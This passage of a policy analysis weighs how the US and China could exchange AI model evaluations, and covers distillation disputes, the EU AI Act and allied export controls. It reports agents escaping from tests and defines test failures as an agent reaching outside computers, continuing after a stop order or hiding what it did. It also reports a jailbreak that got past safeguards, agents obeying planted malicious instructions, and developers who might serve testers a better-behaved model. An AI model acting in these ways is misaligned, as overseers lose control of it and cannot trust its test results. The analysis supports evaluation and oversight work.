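The two governments could start by sharing only their test methods, such as the questions they put to a model and the rules for scoring its answers. Each side would learn which dangers the other looks for. Sheehan thinks each side can also learn from such talks whether the other has thought seriously about a risk, which it can't learn from an official's assurance. But a method for testing whether a model can design a new pathogen may help someone build a model that can. Sheehan would accept sharing a technique that made even an adversary's models 25% safer and 2% more capable, but would share only general approaches where the details are too risky. A test also becomes less useful once developers can train their models on its questions. A government bent on containment would willingly share its older methods and keep back its best tests of cyber and biological skills,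 but a sincere government might do the same.

At the next level, each side would share the results of tests on its own models. The receiving side has to trust the owner's choice of tests, which can matter a great deal. When CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found that DeepSeek's own published results put the model on par with American models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are secret, it was on par with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Sharing results could embarrass the owner, and results for unreleased models would show a rival what is coming. A government trying to contain China would probably refuse to share results for unreleased models, or any that made American models look dangerous.

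At the third level, evaluators would query a model through the same interface as paying customers. They could measure how easily a user gets around the safeguards, but when the model refused a request, they would not know whether it was capable of the task. The owner could also read and keep the evaluators' secret questions, or recognise their account and give them a more cautious version of the model. The owner would worry most about distillation, because the answers could be used to train another model. A government trying to contain China would have little reason to refuse a few thousand queries to a product already on sale, though it would object to millions.

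At the fourth level, the owner would switch off some safeguards and supervise the tests. Evaluators would learn what the model can do without them, but during the session they would also control a more dangerous tool than any customer has. A government trying to contain China would probably refuse, because the tests would show Beijing how large the American lead was and let Chinese officials prepare for it. A sincere government might also refuse tests of cyberattack skills, but it could more easily accept tests of whether an AI agent stays within its instructions, so the two kinds of government are likely to differ most at this level.

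The last level is access to the model's weights. An evaluator who has them can run any test in private, study the model's internal workings and retrain it, and the owner can never get them back. CAISI noted in its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust. No American government is likely to give China the weights of the best American closed models, so nobody could infer its motives from a refusal. Cai has also ruled out intrusive audits of Chinese weights.

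### What testers have learned from Chinese models

The US and UK governments already have the fifth level of access to many Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and that November it published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. In July 2026, UK AISI compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and worked with CAISI to test Kimi K3.

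| Testers and date | Chinese models | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 sets of tests, including security | Behind the best US model on almost every set |
| CAISI, November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | The best Chinese model at its release, behind leading US models |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine sets of tests in five fields | About eight months behind |
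| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber skills | Level with closed models released four to seven months earlier |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Two cyber tests | Well behind the strongest US models |

CAISI ran V4 Pro's weights on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup, and chose its tests before seeing the results. The gap was small in mathematics and large in cybersecurity, where V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult challenges and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI based the 32% estimate on a subset of the challenges.

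The 2025 comparison also covered security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

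UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their cyber tests. In one, a model has to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The other test was the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished it in one attempt in ten, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

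The testers worked on closed American models with the safeguards switched off, which is the fourth level of access. American developers have therefore already given a friendly government the kind of access that would matter most to China. Cooperation also lets developers fix faults early. A minister quoted in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described UK AISI as working directly with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use.

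Chinese institutes can download the open models that some American companies publish, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but these are not the companies' strongest. If China offered an open model for testing, Washington would gain almost nothing new, so giving access to a closed American model in return would be close to a gift. That would be a more convincing signal to Beijing than an even trade, but it would be harder to defend in Congress.

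Beijing may remove the imbalance itself by restricting access to Chinese models. Citing the Financial Times, Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights. If China stopped these downloads, American and British testers would also need permission to evaluate the other side's models. Exchanging access would then be easier to justify in Washington but would prove less to Beijing, because even a government trying to contain China would want to know what the closed Chinese models could do.

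### How have Chinese officials reacted?

The known official Chinese replies concern accusations of copying, not the test scores. State media have praised the openness that makes the tests possible. Global Times' *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) presented Kimi K3 as proof of a "Chinese approach" that is more open than the West's.

Chinese developers have reason to be wary of the tests, because American officials use the results to promote American products. When CAISI published its 2025 comparison, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. In a Just Security article whose title pairs testing Chinese AI with restricting it, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department complained that American testing of Chinese models had been slow and that UK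 AISI's publications had covered only American systems until 2026.

China has also used a security finding against an American product. According to Xiao, the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model. Each side can therefore expect the other to use a bad result as a reason to restrict its products, whatever the evaluators intended.

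### The distillation dispute

Evaluating a model and distilling it both involve sending it many questions and recording the answers. American officials who see distillation as theft may therefore see a Chinese testing team as thieves too.

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese companies of stealing American AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called this a "slanderous smear" and told Washington to "cease technological containment and suppression of China", according to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* argued that the British and American test results supported the charge. A developer that agrees to tests therefore has to consider that the results may be used as evidence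 against it.

China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The two claims are in some tension, though companies often use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission.

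On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued the joint advisory that China's Commerce Ministry later called groundless. They named Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot among companies that had "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The agencies said the Chinese government may have known about this. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China's AI was the result of self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

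Serious testing can involve similar amounts of text. UK AISI and CAISI allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated network attack, so ten attempts could use a billion. Much of that would be the model reprocessing its own earlier work, which is less useful for training than new answers. Still, a query limit low enough to satisfy American companies on its own would be too low for a serious test, so they would also need to control who keeps the transcripts.

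### Export law and dangerous results

American export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Asking a model questions does not normally give the tester its source code, but a Chinese engineer who discusses with the developer how its safeguards work might receive controlled technology. The organisers would therefore want written approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before the first session. BIS also restricts chip exports to China, so giving it a say over the tests would make it harder to keep safety work separate from export controls.

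Access can also end suddenly. In June 2026, a suspension cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic models while Washington was showing that it would use export controls on finished models. A Chinese institute that had spent months preparing to test one of those models would have been unable to do so. Beijing would reasonably ask for a written promise that Washington will not withdraw access during an exchange.

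Another obstacle is that a good test finds faults that can be exploited. If Chinese evaluators discover a prompt that defeats an American model's safeguards, anyone who learns of it can use it until the developer fixes the problem. Intelligence agencies on either side might prefer to keep the discovery secret and exploit it. A developer can fix a closed model for everyone who uses it, but cannot fix copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

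### Who would do the testing?

CAISI is the obvious American partner because it already tests models from both countries. But its official tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems", and it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". A Chinese developer could reasonably see it as an inspector working for a competitor. CAISI also cannot offer China access to a closed model unless the company that owns it consents.

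China has no single equivalent. The closest is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. As of June 2025, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, and its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

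Several of its members, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have evaluated models. Some of their tests check for answers that the government thinks would damage China's image, and others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

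The power to make Chinese companies take part belongs to the regulators who run the country's compulsory registration and testing of models. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, since companies and universities know most about frontier AI while governments make the decisions. A workable Chinese team might consist of testers from the Shanghai laboratory and the academy, with CnAISDA issuing the invitations and a regulator telling the developer to cooperate. CnAISDA alone could discuss methods but could not promise access to a model.

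### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose the two governments agree that their first exchange will test whether AI agents stay within their instructions. The subject suits both because Xi and Amodei have each said that people must keep control of AI, and because the tests need not teach anyone to build a weapon. Each side nominates a closed model already on sale, such as one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. CAISI tests the Chinese model, and the Chinese team tests the American one.

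In the first two months, the teams agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might try to reach a computer outside the exercise, continue after an order to stop, or hide what it has done. Each developer then records a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code calculated from the model's files that would change if anyone altered them. The teams show each other their proposed tasks only after the fingerprints are recorded, so that neither developer can train its model to pass. Each team proposes 60 tasks and may strike out any of the other team's tasks that it considers dangerous. A random draw then picks 30 from each list.

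In the fourth month, the teams meet in a third country, as Xiao suggests for technical exchanges. The venue might be a government building in Singapore. The models stay on their owners' servers, and the room contains only terminals with a secure connection. The developers switch off the filters that normally block some requests. An engineer from each company sits with the other side's testers and can stop a run. The testers may not bring in phones or storage devices.

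The teams also have to make sure that neither developer has substituted a better-behaved model. A fingerprint of the model's files is not enough, because the testers cannot see which files the remote servers are running. They can ask the model they are testing and the publicly sold version the same harmless questions and compare the answers, which would expose a crude substitution but not a careful one.

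Each model attempts the 60 tasks five times, which makes 300 runs. No run may use more than a million tokens, the budget CAISI set for its hardest software and cyber tests of V4 Pro. At 50 tokens a second, the longest runs would take about five and a half hours. With 30 running at once, the whole set would take a little over two days.

The teams publish a joint report giving the number of failures of each kind, the conditions of the test and any points on which they disagree. They withhold the transcripts, the exact tasks and the prompts that caused failures. The transcripts remain on a machine in the room, and the host wipes it once both teams have checked the scores. If the testers find a serious flaw, they give the details to the developer immediately and publish nothing about it for 90 days to allow time for a fix.

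Suppose the American model fails in 12 of its 300 runs and the Chinese model in 21, or 4% and 7%. With so few failures, the gap could be due to chance, and neither government could honestly claim that its model was safer. Even if a model had no failures in 300 independent runs, that would only rule out a true failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If a model behaves the same way every time it attempts a task, there are in effect only 60 results, and the limit rises to about 5%.

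Running the models would be cheap. At DeepSeek's list price for V4 Pro's output, $3.48 per million tokens, 300 million tokens cost about $1,000. Even at ten times that price, generating that many tokens with each of the two models would cost about $20,000 in total. Staff would cost more, about $1.3 million if each side needed eight specialists for four months at $20,000 a month each. Adding half a million for the room, equipment, interpreters and travel would bring the total to about $1.8 million. Both governments could easily afford this, so the money itself cannot serve as a signal.

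### Would the exchange reassure Beijing?

A containing government would be moderately more reluctant than a sincere one to hold the exchange. It would dislike giving Chinese officials a close look at an American model without its filters, and it would lose some control over how the world compares the two countries' models. But it would also learn about a closed Chinese model, and it could offer an older American model that reveals little. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sincere government would hold the exchange with probability 0.3 and a containing one with probability 0.1. Beijing's estimate that Washington is sincere would then rise from 30% to 56%. Offering the newest model on sale would be more convincing, because a containing government would be less willing to reveal it.

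Chinese testers would know firsthand that they had used the model, but other officials in Beijing would have to rely on the testers' word and the joint report. Some might suspect that the Americans had supplied a specially prepared model.

Its main weakness is that it may not last. Washington could cancel the next round at any time, although it could not take back what the Chinese team had already learned. A single test also becomes outdated when the developer releases its next model. Regular exchanges scheduled over several years would be more convincing because they would be an installment cost, but after the June suspension Beijing would want some assurance that Washington would keep to the schedule.

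The risk to the United States if China backed out would be small. Both teams would test in the same week, the weights would never leave their owners' servers, and the 300 million tokens would be less than a sixth of two billion, the least that "billions" could mean in the September advisory. The remaining risk is that someone remembers a prompt that defeats the safeguards and uses it before the developer can respond. A sincere government could accept that risk for tests of obedience to instructions, but probably not for tests of cyberattack skills.

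### What Bessent has promised

The Trump administration has so far discussed only the lowest level of access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in prepared remarks on 10 November 2026 that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not promise to share results or let Chinese testers use an American model.

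Still, methods for testing before release would be useful. UK AISI and CAISI could examine Kimi K3 only after its launch, when any serious danger would already have reached the public. Bessent also said that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". In May, however, he had talked about spreading American practices and values around the world, and according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead. If "exchange" means that Americans explain their methods and the Chinese adopt them, it will not meet Cai's condition of reciprocity.

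Bessent did not repeat the point after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, at least in the remarks Reuters reported. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him on 20 November celebrating an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. He also said American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention testing. Summit reports omit much, so officials may still be working out the details.

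For now, Bessent's statement is close to cheap talk, and Beijing has little reason to treat it as better evidence than the statement about shared risks in the earlier example. Washington could easily improve on it by naming the agency that will take part, setting a date and sending China one complete test procedure that CAISI uses on American models.

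## What can European and other allied governments signal on their own?

Most frontier developers are American, so no European government can halt their training runs or let Chinese testers use their closed models. But US allies control access to their markets, invitations to their meetings and exports of chipmaking machines. They have used all three in ways that Beijing could read as evidence about Western intentions.

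### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds any company whose models reach users in the EU, wherever the company is based. American companies are the leading suppliers, so much of the compliance cost falls on them (Nagrath 2026, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*). The Act's main rules for frontier developers cover general-purpose models, which other companies use to build many kinds of AI systems. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

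Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

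These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine model providers only on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty in New York or Illinois.

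Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it doesn't comply. No official can do this under the American state laws. However, the Act mostly regulates what companies sell in Europe, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or development before they reach the market. An American company could keep a new model out of Europe and still use it at home to build the next one.

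So far the Commission has only asked for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

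On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their agents had escaped from tests, and which incidents had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to be ready to go further, as far as imposing fines and removing models from the market. It also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

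### Evidence about Europe, the West or neither?

Nagrath thinks the Act could make it harder for the United States to keep its lead over China. If she is right, a European government whose main aim was to contain China would have had a reason to oppose it. The Act is therefore some evidence that containing China is not the EU's main aim.

But the EU has other reasons to regulate American companies. Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models so that it doesn't depend on American or Chinese ones. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, has questioned whether another EU technology law, the Digital Markets Act, is partly a way to raise money from American companies. Beijing could also see European regulation as protectionism.

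The Act also does little to meet Chinese state television's demand that a government start with its own companies, because the EU has few frontier developers and the Act mainly limits foreign ones. Some of those are Chinese, and if the Commission fined DeepSeek before it fined OpenAI, Beijing might see the Act itself as containment.

The Act is even weaker evidence about the West as a whole, because the most powerful Western government objects to such rules. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation of AI on the grounds that it would harm innovation. Chinese commentators already treat Europe and the United States as separate actors when the two disagree. In Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University interpreted a European dispute with Washington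 over chipmaking machines as a sign that America's allies resent its policy. On that view, a reassuring act by Brussels shows that Europe has broken with Washington and gives China no reassurance about Washington itself.

### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, which he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Other Conservatives also objected, and reports that September of alleged Chinese spying in Parliament strengthened their case. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

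China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and that they would work together to understand the risks, but they accepted no binding limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on plans to test new models before release.

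China kept taking part in the summits, but the participants did not always agree. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the main declaration. The United States refused to sign, and so did Britain, which had brought China into the first summit.

The invitation did hurt Sunak politically. But a British government that wanted to contain China could have accepted the same damage to learn what Chinese officials thought or to make the summit look more important, so the invitation did little to show that Britain didn't want containment. The United States also weakened the message when BIS extended its controls on AI chips two weeks before the summit.

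Allied governments then built a more exclusive body for the technical work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024, brought together government testers from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, and it had no obvious institute to send, since CnAISDA did not yet exist. But Kenya was a member despite having no frontier developer, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the founders had chosen members partly for political reasons.

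The members could invite CnAISDA to observe one of their joint testing exercises. They would be sharing only their methods, so this would prove little about anyone's motives. But it would begin to meet Cai's demand that China help set the terms, and Singapore or Kenya could send the invitation if Washington did not want to.

### Dutch limits on chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and export curbs prevent it from selling them to China, according to Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*. In 2023, under American pressure, the Dutch government also restricted exports of some of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and China protested.

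The Dutch export controls weaken any reassurance from Europe because they directly slow Chinese chipmaking, while the AI Act and the Bletchley summit gave China nothing it could use. The controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, however strictly the EU regulates OpenAI.

The Dutch government is now resisting further limits. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines. If they didn't, Washington would impose its own. The bill would also restrict repairs to machines already in China, and without ASML's maintenance Chinese factories would start losing output within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

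The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also complained that the United States was still allowing some advanced AI chips to go to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. "That doesn't add up," he said (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The day before, the Dutch foreign minister had been in Beijing, where the two governments agreed to keep talking about export controls.

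Beijing should not read too much good will into this. Chinese customers accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and the company's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut its revenue by 14% to 15%. A Dutch government that privately wanted to hold China back might still oppose a ban to protect that revenue. The Dutch are also defending their right to set their own export controls, but they have not offered to lift the existing ones. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič made the same distinction on 30 November, when he said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls had no leaks.

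A Dutch offer to loosen the 2023 controls on chipmaking machines would be more informative. The machines would help China make its own chips, and a government trying to contain China would dislike that more than selling it finished chips, which it could stop doing later. The offer would also be riskier, because the Netherlands could not take the machines back if relations worsened.

### Allied signals on the four tests

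| Act | Would a containing ally refuse? | Could Beijing see it? | How durable is it? | Risk if China gives nothing in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the AI Act against US developers | Possibly, since it burdens China's main rivals | Fines and withdrawals, but not companies' confidential reports | Fairly durable, since repeal needs the European Parliament and most member states | Low |
| Invite China to a summit | Probably not | Yes | Until the next summit | Low |
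| Invite China to joint testing | Probably not, if members share only methods | Yes | Members could stop inviting it | Low |
| Refuse to widen lithography controls | Possibly, but lost sales are a reason to refuse in any case | Yes, while ASML keeps selling and repairing machines | Depends on US pressure | Moderate |
| Loosen lithography controls | Usually | Yes, once machines arrive | New licences can stop, but delivered machines remain | High |

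The AI Act's greatest strength as a signal is its durability, but the EU has already softened parts of it. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, but left the fines for general-purpose models in place.

Even an act that passed all four tests would mainly reveal the ally's aims. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is sincere, and that the EU is equally likely to enforce its law whether or not Washington is sincere. Enforcement then leaves Beijing's estimate at 30%, however much it costs the Europeans.

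### How can allies affect what Washington reveals?

Beijing may learn about US intentions from Washington's reaction to a European act, even when the act itself reveals nothing about them. If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw a dangerous model, the US government would have to accept the order or resist it. To use invented figures, a sincere government might accept it with probability 0.6 and one seeking containment with probability 0.3. If Beijing initially saw a 30% chance that Washington was sincere, acceptance would raise that estimate to 46% and resistance would lower it to 20%. The test could therefore backfire, and on recent evidence Washington would probably resist.

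Allies could also increase the penalty the United States would face for breaking a promise. In the earlier power-shift example, Washington would break its promise after two years, when the advantage from doing so (80 points and doubling every year) exceeded the 50-point penalty. If the EU had written the same limit into its own law, American companies that abandoned the limit would also lose access to the European market. If Washington valued that access at 40 points, the total penalty would be 90, and Washington would keep its promise for another year, until the advantage reached 160.

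The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage, because American efforts to limit Chinese chipmaking depend on ASML. The Dutch government could tell Washington that it would cooperate on lithography only as long as the United States kept a promise to limit its own developers. But as Yoder's doubts about allies imply, European officials who share American worries about China might not want to punish Washington for a tougher policy. The MATCH Act would also weaken this leverage by allowing Washington to impose the controls without Dutch consent.

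The EU can more easily offer a precedent for incident reporting, because American developers already report serious incidents to a foreign authority under the AI Act. US and Chinese negotiators would therefore not have to invent a procedure. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU is friendly to the United States and must keep the reports confidential. Finland and Norway have also proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and twenty other countries and the EU support the idea, according to Uuk. Such a body could give developing countries the voice that Liu and Cai want, but Washington opposes it, so Beijing would have little reason to give Washington credit for it.

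### What allies would pay in Washington

Even modest European measures have brought threats. On 19 October Puzder warned of "devastating" retaliation against European companies if Brussels restricted American technology companies, and urged Europe to drop its "regulatory mindset" because "we're in a race with China" (Evans 2026, *US Ambassador Warns EU Of 'Devastating' Retaliation Over Tech Restrictions*). A month earlier the US Justice Department had backed Elon Musk's company X in court against a €120 million EU fine. A department official said it would not tolerate European "regulatory overreach" (Boston 25 News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The EU imposed the fine under its rules for online platforms, not the AI Act, but a $600 million fine on OpenAI would presumably provoke at least as strong a response.

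The United States also wants its allies to cooperate more closely against supply risks. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that in November the United States sought to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact, and that EU countries worried that joining would limit their freedom to regulate. An ally that stayed out to reassure Beijing could lose influence over American policy, but joining would make it harder to claim that it had no part in containment.

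European governments can share some of the burden. Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the Commission to stop the MATCH Act, and French President Emmanuel Macron said on 2 December that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. If they kept trading with China or enforced the AI Act despite American retaliation, Beijing would have better evidence that Europe was not helping to contain it. Beijing would also have an incentive to widen the split between Europe and the United States, and Washington might then see reassuring China as a Chinese gain.

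## How far have US–China talks got without costly signals?

The American and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on AI without proof of each other's good faith. Since 2024 they have held at least two rounds of official talks on AI, agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, and promised to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither government gave up much to take these steps, so they give some idea of what two suspicious governments can achieve without costly signals.

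### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides announced no agreement and no second meeting.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments' accounts of the meeting said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up little by agreeing, since it had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. China had not joined them, so its agreement was new. But neither side can inspect the other's command system, and neither was known to want AI to make that decision.

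Trump took office two months later, and the official talks lapsed. He and Xi revived them in Beijing in May 2026. Four days after Trump left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post reported.

Chinese commentators remained suspicious despite the invitation to talk. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also said Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway, which it did in November.

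### The Washington summit

The first round of AI talks under Trump took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson described it as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those consultations to work on a channel for AI incidents. Holding AI talks alongside trade talks involves senior officials, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, and the trade truce expires on 10 January.

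Xi visited from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh among the eight results. The governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

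Bessent said later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments would want to prevent these dangers whatever they thought of each other.

Xi came closer to the subject of containment. He said at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. Neither government's list of results addresses this point.

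### Shenzhen and the missing round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips. Their teams agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's longer Chinese text, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI safety risks, and Trump lists "super intelligence", farm goods and energy as areas for cooperation.

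The Americans made the most specific claims after they returned home. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. He did not say what they would restrict or when the two sides would negotiate them.

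| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next round after September | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Rules for AI, before and during the September summit | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |
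| Military decisions, November | Humans must always be involved | Not in Xinhua's account |
| Joint guardrails, November | Trump said he and Xi had agreed on them | Not in Xinhua's account |

The disagreement over regulation matters more than the differences over names and dates, which are trivial. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump claiming that China supported leaving AI alone, days before Xi spoke of managing it. Both men could welcome a dialogue because it did not require them to settle that disagreement.

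The Shenzhen claims are also weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. Perhaps Bessent made a passing remark by Xi sound like a commitment, or perhaps Beijing did not want to publish a limit on its own army. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

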